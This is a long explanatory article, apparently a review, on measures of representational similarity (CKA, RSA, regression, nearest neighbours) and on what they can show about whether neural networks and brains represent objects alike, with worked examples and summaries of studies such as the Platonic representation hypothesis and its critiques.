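Avitan and Golan fitted W to 4.5 million human choices, with a penalty for departing from each network's original geometry. The temperature T sets how random a network's simulated choices are. In a separate experiment, 30 people had judged the same 1,000 triplets, and the majority answer among the others matched any one person's answer 67.8% of the time. Avitan and Golan set T so that each network's simulated choices were just as variable.

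In each simulation, one of the fitted networks took the place of the human participants and generated a choice for every triplet. Avitan and Golan then reset all 20 networks, including that one, to their original representations, fitted a new W for each, and tested it on images not used in the fitting. Recovery succeeded if the network that had generated the choices had the highest accuracy. They repeated this 600 times at each of 18 sample sizes.

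| Choices used for fitting | How often the true network came first |
|---|---|
| Thousands | below 20% |
| 100,000 | below 50% |
| 4.2 million | below 80% |
| Guessing among 20 | 5% |

The analysis carries information about which network produced the data, and more data improves its accuracy up to a point. But with 100,000 choices, which is already a lot to collect, researchers would identify the wrong network more often than not. When the researchers added ten more networks, the share of correct identifications levelled off near 70%. They also tried the easier task of identifying only the type of training (with labels, without labels, or on images paired with text), and even with 4.2 million choices the answer was right 73.7% of the time.

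The errors were systematic. One network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, repeatedly ranked first at predicting data that other networks had generated. Four of the 20 networks ranked worse than second, on average, at predicting their own data. Differences in the number of fitted weights did not explain these errors, since recovery was no better when every network had the same 500 columns.

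Avitan and Golan traced the failures mainly to two properties of the networks. One is how much the fitting had to change a network's geometry to match people's. When the geometry changed a lot, rival networks could predict the fitted network's choices more easily than that network could itself. This makes sense because the network that generated the choices must be refitted from its original geometry to the human-like one using noisy choices, while a rival that was already close to people needs much less adjustment.

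The other is effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variance. A standard formula, where λᵢ is the variance along principal direction i, is

effective dimensionality = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Effective dimensionality equals 2 for a system that spreads its variance evenly over two directions. It is 1.36 for system A, whose variances are in the ratio 150 to 28. Networks with a higher effective dimensionality after fitting were harder to recover, plausibly because there are more directions to estimate from the same choices.

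The stricter comparison, which used no fitting, made the networks easier to tell apart but predicted people's choices much less accurately. Giving each column its own weight improved prediction, and a full matrix improved it further, but recovery got worse at matched levels of flexibility. With the full matrix and the real human data, several networks came close to the noise ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the rest. This is good evidence that the networks' activity contains the distinctions people use to group objects, but much weaker evidence that any network arranges objects as people do, because the fitting supplied part of the arrangement.

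Han and colleagues had earlier tested whether similarity scores could identify the right network design under easier conditions, using noiseless network activity in place of brain recordings. They compared six designs, and the target was usually a copy of one of them trained from different random starting weights. Ridge regression picked the right design for most layers, but it ranked a wrong design first for several layers in three of the networks. In one case, the target network had no recurrent connections, which feed signals back into earlier processing, but the best match was a network that has them. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain might have reported evidence for recurrence. CKA always ranked the right design first, though some wrong designs scored close to it.

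The layer-matching test in which linear regression did far worse than CKA is a less fair comparison. Avitan and Golan point out that Kornblith and colleagues did not cross-validate the regression, so overfitting may explain its poor result. They also note that when Han and colleagues left the right design out of the candidates, regression was somewhat less likely than CKA to pick a network of the wrong family. That situation is closer to real research, where the brain itself is never one of the candidates.

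Together, the two studies show that noise is only part of the problem. They don't establish how often researchers pick the wrong network when fitting networks to brain recordings, because the noise in such recordings is much harder to simulate than variation in choices. Avitan and Golan decline to extend their percentages to that case. One remedy is to test networks on items for which they make different predictions. Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) announces a review of this approach by Golan and two colleagues.

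### Whether many dimensions are enough

If a linear map can combine the directions in a network's activity freely, a network with more directions gives the map more ways to fit brain responses. A high score might then reflect the variety of the network's activity rather than a particular similarity to the brain.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, suggested that some networks may predict neural activity well because their own activity is high-dimensional. They studied networks used to model grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves about. Other researchers had reported that networks trained to track their own position predicted the activity of mouse neurons in the region that contains grid cells almost as well as activity from other mice did. Yet Schaeffer and colleagues trained more than 11,000 networks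 on the task and found that few developed anything like grid cells, and those that did lacked some of their main properties. Among the types of network in the earlier study, those with higher-dimensional activity had higher published predictivity scores, a result the team called preliminary.

*High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* (Elmoznino and Bonner, 2024) provided much fuller evidence. Across 568 network layers, those with higher effective dimensionality tended to better predict responses in monkey IT cortex and in a human area involved in recognising objects. The relationship held when networks were compared at the same layer, so depth and the number of units can't fully explain it. Overfitting can't explain it either, since the scores came from images not used for fitting, and the relationship also appeared with RSA, which involves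 no fitting.

Elmoznino and Bonner offer a simple account of how this could happen. Suppose that the brain and each network represent some selection of the many ways in which natural images vary. A network that represents more of them is more likely to include the brain's selection, even if it was never specially aligned with the brain. On this account, high-dimensional networks would predict the brain better even if the brain's representations were low-dimensional. The score would rise even as the network gained dimensions that the brain lacks, because a one-way test doesn't penalise them.

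Elmoznino and Bonner do not regard dimensionality as a mere artefact, however. Networks with higher effective dimensionality were also better at learning new object categories from 50 examples each. Their account also requires some alignment to begin with, because extra dimensions help only if they have a reasonable chance of being relevant. Conwell and colleagues found no link between effective dimensionality and prediction across trained networks of very different designs. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that a network's design can change how its variance is spread for reasons unrelated to what it has learned, so only networks of similar design are comparable.

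Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, separated the two ingredients mathematically. They write the error of a ridge regression as a sum over the network's principal directions:

error = Σ Wᵢ Eᵢ(p)

Here Wᵢ is the share of the neural variance along direction i, so it measures alignment. Eᵢ(p) is the fraction of that share still unpredicted after fitting on p items. It depends on the network's variances and shrinks faster for directions with high variance. In the worked example, 84% of B's variance lies along A's first axis and 0.3% along its second, which gives the in-sample score of 0.85. The other 15% lies along patterns that A does not have, so reweighting cannot recover it.

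Because the variances and the alignment are separate, Canatar and colleagues could combine the variances from one stage of a network with the alignment from another and calculate the resulting error. Using the alignment of a late stage lowered the error for monkey IT, and using the variances of an early stage lowered it for V1. They also found that training improves a network's predictions mainly by improving its alignment. Two networks can therefore have the same error for different reasons, and effective dimensionality alone cannot explain the score because it ignores alignment.

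*Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About The Brain?*, a 2024 opinion piece by Schaeffer, Khona and others, makes a stronger version of the sceptical argument. It argues that by selecting networks for their regression scores, neuroscientists have mostly rediscovered general properties of linear regression.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether dimensionality alone could explain how well a model's features predict brain responses. They gave every word a random list of numbers and passed it through a fixed random transformation to make feature sets of up to 2,048 columns. These features distinguish one word from another but contain no information about meaning or grammar, so "dog" is no closer to "wolf" than to "hammer". As the dimensionality of the random features increased, their correlation with fMRI responses rose and then levelled off near R = 0.04. The best layers of language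 and speech models exceeded 0.1 with fewer dimensions. Both figures are averages over a large part of the cortex, including many voxels outside the language areas.

The result counts strongly against the idea that any sufficiently rich set of features would do as well as a language model. It challenges Elmoznino and Bonner's account less, because that account already requires some alignment and random word codes have very little. Cheng and colleagues also used a different measure, intrinsic dimension, which counts the directions needed to describe a curved surface, and they studied language rather than vision.

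Across layers of the trained models, intrinsic dimension correlated at 0.72 with how well a layer predicted fMRI responses. Both tended to peak in the middle layers, where the researchers could also read out the most information about meaning. They think that learning abstract features of language raises both. When they trained a speech model directly on people's brain responses, its predictions improved, its intrinsic dimension rose and it carried more information about meaning. This supports their explanation, but intrinsic dimension is only a count of directions, so it cannot identify which features of language the model and the brain share.

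## Comparing which items are close together: mutual nearest neighbours

The wide gap between animals and tools gives systems A and B a linear CKA of 0.97, although they differ on whether a dog is closer to a wolf or to a cat. The mutual nearest-neighbour score depends only on which items lie closest to each item, not on how wide the gaps are. It should therefore be good at detecting a difference like this one, though that depends on how many neighbours the researcher counts.

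### Counting shared neighbours

The researcher picks a number k and lists each item's k nearest neighbours in both systems. The score is the share of neighbours that appear on both lists, averaged over all n items:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |Aₖ(i) ∩ Bₖ(i)| / k

Here Aₖ(i) is the set of the k items nearest to item i in system A, and the vertical bars count how many of them are also in Bₖ(i). The order of the neighbours doesn't matter.

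Two unrelated systems will share some neighbours by luck. If B's neighbours have nothing to do with A's, each of an item's k neighbours in A has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being on B's list, because that list contains k of the n − 1 other items. The expected score is therefore k/(n − 1), as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves. For the six items in the worked example, the results are as follows.

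| k | Score for A and B | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

With k = 1, the dog's neighbour is the wolf in A and the cat in B, and the neighbours of the other five items also differ between the two systems. With k = 2, each item's neighbours are the rest of its category, so the systems match perfectly. With k = 5, each item's neighbours are all the other items, so any two systems would score 1.

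The size of k relative to n therefore sets how fine a distinction the score tests. Adding items has the same effect as lowering k. If the stimulus set also contained fifty breeds of dog, the dog's two nearest neighbours would probably both be breeds, and A and B would have to agree on which breeds those were to keep their perfect score at k = 2.

The score stays the same under rotation and any other change that leaves each item with the same nearest neighbours, such as moving the animals twice as far from the tools. Stretching the second axis fivefold in both systems lowers the score at k = 2 from 1 to 0.5, because the dog is then closer to the hammer than to one of the other animals.

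A measure that compares only nearest neighbours can also miss large rearrangements. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) constructs a case with three tight clusters of equal size. Suppose the clusters are animals, plants and tools, and the plants lie near the animals in one system but near the tools in the other. If k is one less than the cluster size, each item's neighbours are the rest of its own cluster in both systems, and the score is 1.

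### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues used the score to support the hypothesis that networks trained on different kinds of data, for different purposes, are converging on one representation, a "shared statistical model of reality". Most later work using the score responds to that claim. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. In the hypothesis, images and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and a network that learned enough from either would recover the structure behind both.

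"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that networks' representations should converge, partly because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger networks should also get closer to the best available representation, and networks tend to settle on simple solutions, which leaves them less room to differ.

They also give a mathematical argument for networks that learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. At its best, such a network f gives two observations a and b an inner product of

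⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur close together. The inner product is high when two things turn up together more often than chance would predict. Now suppose that every event in the world produces exactly one image and one sentence, and that no two events produce the same ones. Two images then occur together exactly as often as the corresponding sentences do, so a network trained on images and one trained on text would learn the same inner products, and hence the same representational geometry.

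Real images and sentences don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and suggest that the information shared by two kinds of data limits how well networks trained on them can match.

Their main test used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. Vision networks received the images, language models received the captions, and the team compared each image's ten nearest neighbours with those of its caption. They did this for every pairing of a vision layer with a language layer and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to score higher with the vision networks.

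The scores rose to 0.16, so an image and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten neighbours. The score expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. The team left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

Huh and colleagues chose this score after CKA had shown only a very weak trend. They argue that the exact similarity a network assigns to two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. They also tried a version of CKA that counts only pairs of near neighbours, and the trend became clearer as they reduced k, the number of neighbours considered. The support for the hypothesis therefore depends partly on the choice of measure. The hypothesis predicts one shared geometry, which would include the distances between unrelated things, but its clearest support comes from a score that leaves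 those distances out.

This test compares networks only with other networks, not with people. Huh and colleagues briefly discuss brains, relying on other researchers' studies, but they also make a small comparison with human vision themselves. They arranged colours by how often the colours occur near each other in photographs, and separately by how language models represent colour words. Both arrangements roughly resembled a standard map of how people perceive colour differences.

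To extend the main result to humans, a researcher would have to replace one network's table with a human one, made from brain recordings or similarity judgments of the same items, and count the shared neighbours again. Without that comparison, applying the result to humans assumes that brains are converging on the same representation as networks. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses that assumption to predict that the factors that bring networks closer to each other, such as scale, will also bring them closer to the brain.

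### Searching among millions of images

In the small example, raising k from 1 to 2 hid the disagreement between A and B. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Wikipedia test hid disagreement in a similar way, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is a coarse standard. When the gallery (the set of items to search for neighbours) is so small, an image's nearest neighbour may not resemble it much. Two networks can then pick the same neighbour because the gallery contains no closer match.

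They kept the 1,024 image-caption pairs but looked for their neighbours in larger galleries, first of a million pairs from Wikipedia and then of 15 million from the web. The vision network was DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled photographs, and the language model was OpenLLaMA. From the original gallery to the largest, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. A score of 0.008 with k = 10 means that an image and its caption share, on average, less than a tenth of one neighbour out of ten. Most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates the team had failed to remove.

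With more candidates, each network finds closer neighbours by its own measure of similarity. These can be sensible matches and still differ between networks. For a captioned photograph of a car, the vision network's nearest neighbour may be a photograph of a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same model of car.

The fall in image-text scores is informative because a larger gallery does not make every pair of networks diverge. For two language models of different sizes, the score at k = 1 stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 as the gallery grew to a million items. For two sizes of DINOv2, it stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. Scores between DINOv2 and the vision half of CLIP, the image-text network, were lower than these but still far more stable than scores between images and text. Image-text scores still fell with other models, with newly chosen layers, and with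 detailed captions of about 500 words, although the detailed captions raised the scores overall.

A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level in a gallery of 15 million, but Koepke and colleagues argue that beating chance is the wrong standard for convergence, since two identical representations would have the same neighbours however large the gallery. This is a good argument against the claim that networks are arriving at one representation, but not against the weaker claim that they have something in common.

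When the team kept k at 1% of the gallery, almost exactly the proportion used in the original test, the score between images and text remained stable as the gallery grew. In a gallery of a million items, the advantage of stronger language models disappeared at k = 10 but returned at k = 10,000. So the trend that Huh and colleagues reported is real, but it concerns broad groupings. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found that neighbour agreement, unlike the trend in CKA, survives recalibration against shuffled data. Its neighbour scores also used ten neighbours out of 1,024, so this result concerns broad groupings too.

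### Newer models and extra captions

If language models are converging with vision networks, their neighbour scores should keep rising as the language models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested this on the original 1,024 pairs. They fitted a straight line relating benchmark results to neighbour scores with DINOv2 for 19 of the earlier language models, then used it to predict the neighbour scores of 36 newer ones.

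The line had some success when the benchmark measured text prediction (R² = 0.49) or common sense (R² = 0.30). For benchmarks of science, general knowledge, logic and arithmetic, R² ranged from −0.58 to −1.75, so the newer models' average would have been a better prediction than the line.

That shows only that the old line no longer fits. Better evidence of a plateau is that newer models that outperformed the best earlier ones on these benchmarks did not have higher neighbour scores. The vision network was always DINOv2, so it may be limiting the score, although all four sizes of DINOv2 gave the same result. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if vision networks and language models improved together.

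Another of their experiments shows a weakness in the mutual nearest-neighbour measure. The original test had one caption per image, but many captions can fit one image. When the team increased the number of captions per image to 11, the score at k = 10 fell from 0.110 to 0.008, while CKA on the same representations stayed between 0.47 and 0.50, and RSA between 0.37 and 0.40.

The neighbour score falls because a caption's nearest neighbours are now mostly other captions of the same image, while the image appears only once, so its neighbours are all other images. The lists stop matching even though neither network has changed how it arranges the material. Koepke and colleagues therefore treat this fall as a limitation of the test rather than as evidence that the representations differ. A study that compared several photographs of each object with a single human rating per object could have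 the same problem.

### Coarse and fine agreement in ImageNet

To find out what images and text do have in common, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with captions written by Google's Gemini. They compared DINOv2 with 12 language models. For comparison, they measured how well different vision networks agree with each other on the same photographs.

Agreement between images and text reached 83 to 92% of the vision-only level with CKA, but only 51 to 58% with RSA using Spearman correlation. The gap arises because a few strong directions dominate CKA, while Spearman correlation also depends on the order of the many distances that differ only slightly.

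The team confirmed this by rebuilding each representation from its strongest principal directions and adding the weaker ones step by step. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, the RSA score peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. Those three directions accounted for less than a third of the variance in either network but 80% of the weight in CKA. CKA fell by only 0.01 over the same range. Results were similar for eleven other language models.

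When the team compared two vision networks, or two language models, adding the weaker directions lowered RSA by at most 0.02. If those directions were just noise, they would have lowered it more. Networks therefore share this finer structure only with networks trained on the same kind of data.

Longer captions narrowed the gap between images and text, but the improvement stopped once captions reached 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap comes from how the networks organise information rather than from details the captions leave out. This is plausible, though a longer caption by the same writer may still omit the same kinds of detail, such as exact shape or texture.

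When the team computed RSA separately within each class, agreement between images and text reached 77 to 85% of the vision-only level, a larger share than for all the photographs together. Given good captions, a language model evidently recovers a fair amount of the order among pictures of the same kind of thing, so the result doesn't fit a simple division into shared categories and unshared details. Agreement was weakest in the overall ranking of distances between individual photographs, where most pairs come from different classes.

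### What coarse agreement is worth

Koepke and colleagues consider broad agreement about categories unsurprising, given how much the networks' training data overlap. It is still a substantive finding, because a vision network that has never processed a sentence and a language model that has never processed an image need not have grouped things even roughly alike. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), who include Phillip Isola, a co-author of the original hypothesis, accept that the shared structure is mostly coarse, but in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* they show how much one can do with it.

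One attempt to match images to captions used no examples of an image with its caption. The method groups the images into 30 clusters and the captions into another 30, then finds the pairing of clusters with the highest CKA. It repeats this on different samples and uses the averaged result to guess which caption goes with which image. It then alternates between finding the rotation that best fits the guesses and using that rotation to improve them.

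Across 21 combinations of vision and language models, an average of 15.4% of the candidates ranked closer than the true match. Random matching would give 50%, and a version of CLIP trained on 400 million image-caption pairs gets 0.06%. The method also sorted small photographs into ten classes using only the class names, with an average accuracy of 47.4%, compared with 10% for guessing. It still worked for most combinations when the images and captions came from different datasets.

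This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, which requires the experimenter to specify which items correspond. Here the method inferred the correspondence from the two geometries, which would have been impossible if they had nothing in common. The match was too loose to identify individual captions reliably, as expected if the shared structure is coarse.

Schnaus and colleagues also applied the method to brain recordings. When they matched one person's fMRI recordings to another's, on average only 3.3% of candidates ranked closer than the true match. When they matched MEG recordings to text, the figure was 49.8%, which is no better than chance. MEG signals are noisy, so this failure is weak evidence that brains and language models have no structure in common, but the success with images and captions doesn't automatically extend to brains. Across a range of scientific data, CKA was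 a better predictor than the neighbour score of where the method would work, possibly because the datasets differed greatly in size.

How strongly coarse agreement supports a shared concept depends on the concept. A and B's perfect score at k = 2 is reasonable evidence that both distinguish animals from tools, but no evidence that they have the same concept of a dog.

Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks*, compared vision networks with human data at both levels. They compared the distances between the 1,854 THINGS objects inferred from people's odd-one-out choices with the distances between the same objects in each network. Like Schnaus and colleagues, they did not specify in advance which objects corresponded. Their method searched for the matching that best preserved the distances, and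 they counted how often an object in the human data was matched to itself in the network, or at least to an object in the same category.

Networks trained like CLIP did best, matching about 20% of objects to themselves, compared with well under 1% for random matching. Networks that had learned from unlabelled images alone were at chance for individual objects but above chance for categories. They might match a hammer in the human data to some tool, but they matched it to the hammer no more often than chance. Takahashi and colleagues attribute CLIP's advantage to language. That would make sense if people think of objects' names and uses when they choose the odd one out, though the networks also learned from different images.

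## Why the measures disagree, and how often

Systems A and B in the worked example match perfectly or not at all, depending on the measure. The table lists their scores. The last column gives the scores after the second axis, on which the systems differ, is stretched fivefold in both.

| Measure | Score for A and B | Score after the stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
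| Linear CKA | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Linear predictivity, weighted by variance | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| RSA, Pearson correlation | 0.83 | −0.44 |
| RSA, Spearman correlation | 0.77 | −0.35 |
| Linear predictivity, plain average | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 1 | 0 | 0 |

The predictivity scores come from a map with no penalty, tested on the six items used to fit it.

### Three choices that produce the gaps

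Much of the disagreement comes from how the measures weight the directions in each system. For A and B, CKA and both versions of linear predictivity average the same two numbers, a perfect match of 1 on the first axis and a match of 1/49 on the second. CKA weights the axes by both systems' variances, which puts 97% of the weight on the first axis and gives a score of 0.97. Predictivity weighted by B's variances puts 84% there and gives 0.85, while the unweighted version puts 50% there and gives 0.51.

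The last column shows the effect of invariance. The plain average stays at 0.51 because an unpenalised regression can rescale any axis, while CKA falls sharply. Which behaviour is better depends on whether the length of an axis matters. The stretch is trivial if a later layer can simply undo it. But if a longer axis means that a distinction plays a larger part in what the system does, the stretch is a real change that the plain average doesn't detect.

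Measures also differ in whether they depend on short or long distances. RSA gives A and B a high score because most of the distances it compares are the long ones between animals and tools. Spearman correlation is slightly lower than Pearson because ranking shrinks the gap between long and short distances, so disagreements among the short ones count for more. With k = 1, the neighbour score uses only the shortest distance from each item, and A and B differ on those distances.

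### Testing the measures on networks

None of the seven scores is a miscalculation, so choosing between them requires cases in which there is some independent reason to call two representations similar or different. In 2021, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*, set up two such cases using BERT, an early language model from Google with 12 layers of 768 units. They compared CKA with a weighted version of CCA and with Procrustes distance, an older measure that scales two sets of points to the same overall size, rotates one onto the other as closely as possible and reports the distance that remains. (Converted to a similarity from 0 to 1, the Procrustes score for A and B is 0.87.)

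The first test used pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights, on the reasoning that a good measure should score the same layer in both models as similar. Weighted CCA failed because it placed layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model. Random initialisation therefore affected its scores more than even large differences in depth did. CKA did much better, and Procrustes distance fell in between.

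In the second test, the team deleted a layer's principal components, starting with the weakest. They then trained a simple classifier on what remained to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive. They counted a deletion as detected once it produced a larger distance than changing the starting weights did. In the last layer, CKA did not detect the deletions until 97% of the components were gone, leaving about 23. By then the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Procrustes distance detected the loss when 85% of the components were gone, and weighted CCA when 55% were. Ding and colleagues describe CKA as insensitive to changes in all but the top 10 components.

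Both failures come from how the measures weight directions in a representation. CCA can give substantial weight to low-variance directions, where random initialisation adds most of its noise, while CKA gives them almost none.

The team then replaced the two intuitions with a broader check, using Spearman correlation to measure how well each distance tracked differences in what the models could do.

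| What varied between the BERT models | Ability tested | Procrustes | CKA | Weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and starting weights | Matching questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Deleted components and starting weights | Judging film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random seed in the final training stage | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Random seeds in both training stages | Sentence pairs involving numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

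In the third row, models that differed only in random seed ranged from 0 to nearly 60% accuracy on the misleading sentences, and weighted CCA tracked those differences best. So some of its sensitivity to randomness, which looked like a fault in the first test, reflected real differences between the models. Procrustes distance was the most consistent of the three measures, but none of them was much use in the last row.

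### Other tests favour other measures

Ding and colleagues judged measures by a few abilities of a few kinds of model. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) built a much larger benchmark, *ReSi*, with 24 measures and 14 network designs. They argue that similarity has no general ground truth. Two networks can differ in accuracy, robustness, the features they use or their training data, and a measure may reflect one of these differences but not another.

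Two of their six tests check whether networks with different outputs also have different representations, although a difference in output may arise in the final classifier rather than in the representation that feeds it. Another test checks whether the layers of a single network look less alike the further apart they are. For the remaining three, the researchers create groups of networks that are trained in the same way and so should resemble each other. In one of these, they add an artificial clue to the training data that gives away the answer reliably for some networks and unreliably for others. A good measure should rate two networks trained with equally reliable clues as more similar than two trained with clues of different reliability. This test is more relevant to shared concepts than the layer test because it checks whether the networks rely on the same features. But it works only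 if the networks learned to use the clue to different degrees.

Studies that judge measures by other criteria reach different conclusions. Acosta, Conwell and colleagues judged measures by how well they reflect the anatomy of the cortex, and preferred first-order measures, which compare responses directly instead of comparing distances between items. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) tested how well measures recover known structure, such as families of vision models and the hierarchy of areas in human visual cortex. The measures ranked in a consistent order for models and brains, but none captured everything, and a score combining several of them did better than any single measure. The combined score is good for sorting systems into broad groups, but researchers still need the separate measures to find out which property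 two systems share.

Ranking the measures by how well they track behaviour gives yet another ordering, which is disputed. According to *Contravariance Theory*, *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) found that RSA and CKA track behaviour better than ridge regression does. *Contravariance Theory* objects that many of the networks it compared had random filters and performed poorly, and predicts that ridge regression will track behaviour better than RSA and CKA for networks that perform well. Nobody has yet tested that prediction.

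### How often rankings of models change

Different measures partly agree on how they rank networks. That agreement matters to a researcher who wants to know which network is most like the brain, and who may not care whether its score is 0.5 or 0.8. Soni and colleagues compared measures across a large collection of models in 2024, and *Contravariance Theory* reports the correlations as 0.73 between ridge regression and RSA, 0.67 between ridge regression and CKA, and 0.64 between RSA and CKA.

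These correlations are substantial, but the measures can still rank models differently. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, two measures that correlate at 0.73 would disagree about which of two randomly chosen models is better 24% of the time. At 0.64, they would disagree 28% of the time. They would disagree more often about models with similar scores, and the leading models often have similar scores.

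The lowest figure is for RSA and CKA, which is odd because The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls them formally equivalent once RSA includes a centring step. Implementation details evidently matter a good deal. *Contravariance Theory* offers two further explanations. Networks may contain different numbers of copies of the same feature, which changes distances without changing what a regression can predict. That would be a difference between the networks, though perhaps an unimportant one. Alternatively, the recordings may sample some kinds of neuron more heavily than others, which would be a flaw in the data.

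Measures agree much less when they use different data as well as different formulas. In *How aligned are different alignment metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) examined 80 vision models that had scores on all 69 selected tests of similarity to people or other primates. These tests included predicting brain recordings and comparing the mistakes that models and people make. The average correlation between tests was 0.198, and some correlations were negative. Agreement with people on odd-one-out choices correlated more strongly with scores for brain area V1 than with scores for area IT or other tests of behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that all of these tests measure one underlying human-likeness.

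Averaging the tests does not resolve their disagreement. The top two models in the overall Brain-Score ranking were only 71st and 75th on the neural tests, because behavioural scores varied more and so dominated the average. When Ahlert and colleagues averaged each model's ranks instead of its scores, the new ranking correlated at only 0.47 with the official one.

The choice of measure can also affect general conclusions. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* reviews studies of whether better vision models resemble brains or people more closely. Brain-Score rose with object-recognition accuracy, then levelled off. But one study using RSA found that neither scale nor design significantly improved the match to human similarity judgments, and another found that more complex models matched human brain activity less well. These studies also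 used different data, so the measure may not fully explain the disagreement.

The measures sometimes agree closely. In the study of people looking at scenes, CKA and Pearson RSA correlated at 0.91, and both gave the same two routes through the visual system. However, that study compared people with one another to find where in the brain their responses are alike, and areas with more reliable signals had higher scores. Both measures fall when the signal is poor, which is enough to make them agree across areas. They also differed in a way that matters for models. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* found slightly negative RSA scores between language models and some visual areas, meaning that pictures far apart in one tended to be close together in the other. CKA cannot show this pattern because it cannot go below zero.

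*Universal dimensions of visual representation* compared how widely each dimension of a network recurs in other networks with how well it matches the human brain. The pattern was much the same with ridge regression, unpenalised regression and a one-to-one pairing of dimensions, so the flexibility of regression cannot be the source of the result. However, all three methods match dimensions directly, so they are less varied than a comparison that included RSA would be.

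### Measures as averages over linear readouts

Several other measures can be interpreted, as CKA can, as the average agreement between two systems' best linear readouts. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, derive them from one formula. A task assigns a target number to every item, and z is the list of targets. If X is a system's centred table, with M items, the best readout weights w are those that maximise

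(1/M) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀ(aC + bI)w

The first term is large when the readout Xw follows the targets. The second term is a penalty, where C is the covariance matrix of X's columns and I is the identity matrix. The 'a' coefficient sets how heavily it penalizes a strongly active readout, and 'b' sets how heavily it penalizes large weights.

Harvey and colleagues find the best readout from each system for the same task, multiply the two readouts item by item and add up the products. They then average over tasks and normalise. Penalising only large weights (a = 0) gives exactly linear CKA, and penalising only strong activity (b = 0) gives the average squared correlation from CCA. CKA gives directions with little variance so little influence because reading them out requires large weights.

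In the worked example, the best readouts from A and B for separating animals from tools are identical, but the best readouts for predicting the items' positions on A's second axis correlate at only 0.14. CKA's 0.97 and CCA's 0.51 are both averages over all tasks, including these two, but they use different penalties on the readouts.

The account also explains why Procrustes distance is a stricter test. When it is small, the average difference between the two systems' readouts must also be small. The reverse holds only if the systems differ in just a few dimensions. If small differences are spread across many dimensions, the readouts can agree well on average even though no rotation brings the two sets of points close together.

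CKA and CCA give different answers because they rest on different assumptions about what is difficult for the system that uses the activity. The right assumption for a brain area may be wrong for a layer of a language model, which weakens the case for a single correct measure. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the more general point that the changes a measure ignores implicitly define the family of readouts it compares. The choice between measures is not entirely arbitrary, though, because a researcher can base it on what kind of readout is plausible.

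To obtain CKA from this average, Harvey and colleagues assume that the targets for different items are uncorrelated, which makes a task that groups the dog with the saw as likely as one that groups it with the wolf. This is a weakness because people's concepts make some groupings far more useful than others. Harvey and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead pick a fixed set of tasks that suits the systems they are comparing. Their framework also covers only linear regression, and it does not extend to rank-based RSA or nearest neighbours.

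### What the disagreement does to the inference

One defence of the inference is that the choice of measure matters less as networks get better. *Contravariance Theory* proves a version of this for minimal networks, which have no redundant units, when the task is hard enough to require most of their units. If a linear map relates two such networks at two successive layers, their individual units must also correspond, so a loose measure and a strict one agree. RSA and CKA also agree with these measures once the researcher removes duplicated features. Whether real brains and trained networks are close to minimal is an open question that the paper leaves to future work. The correlations of 0.64 to 0.73 suggest that measures applied to raw data have not converged.

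A simpler reply is that disagreement is harmless if the claim names its measure. Height and weight rank people differently, but that doesn't mean people have no size. Similarly, it is true both that A and B have a linear CKA of 0.97 and that they share no nearest neighbours. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) describes choosing a measure as committing to what one cares about in the two systems.

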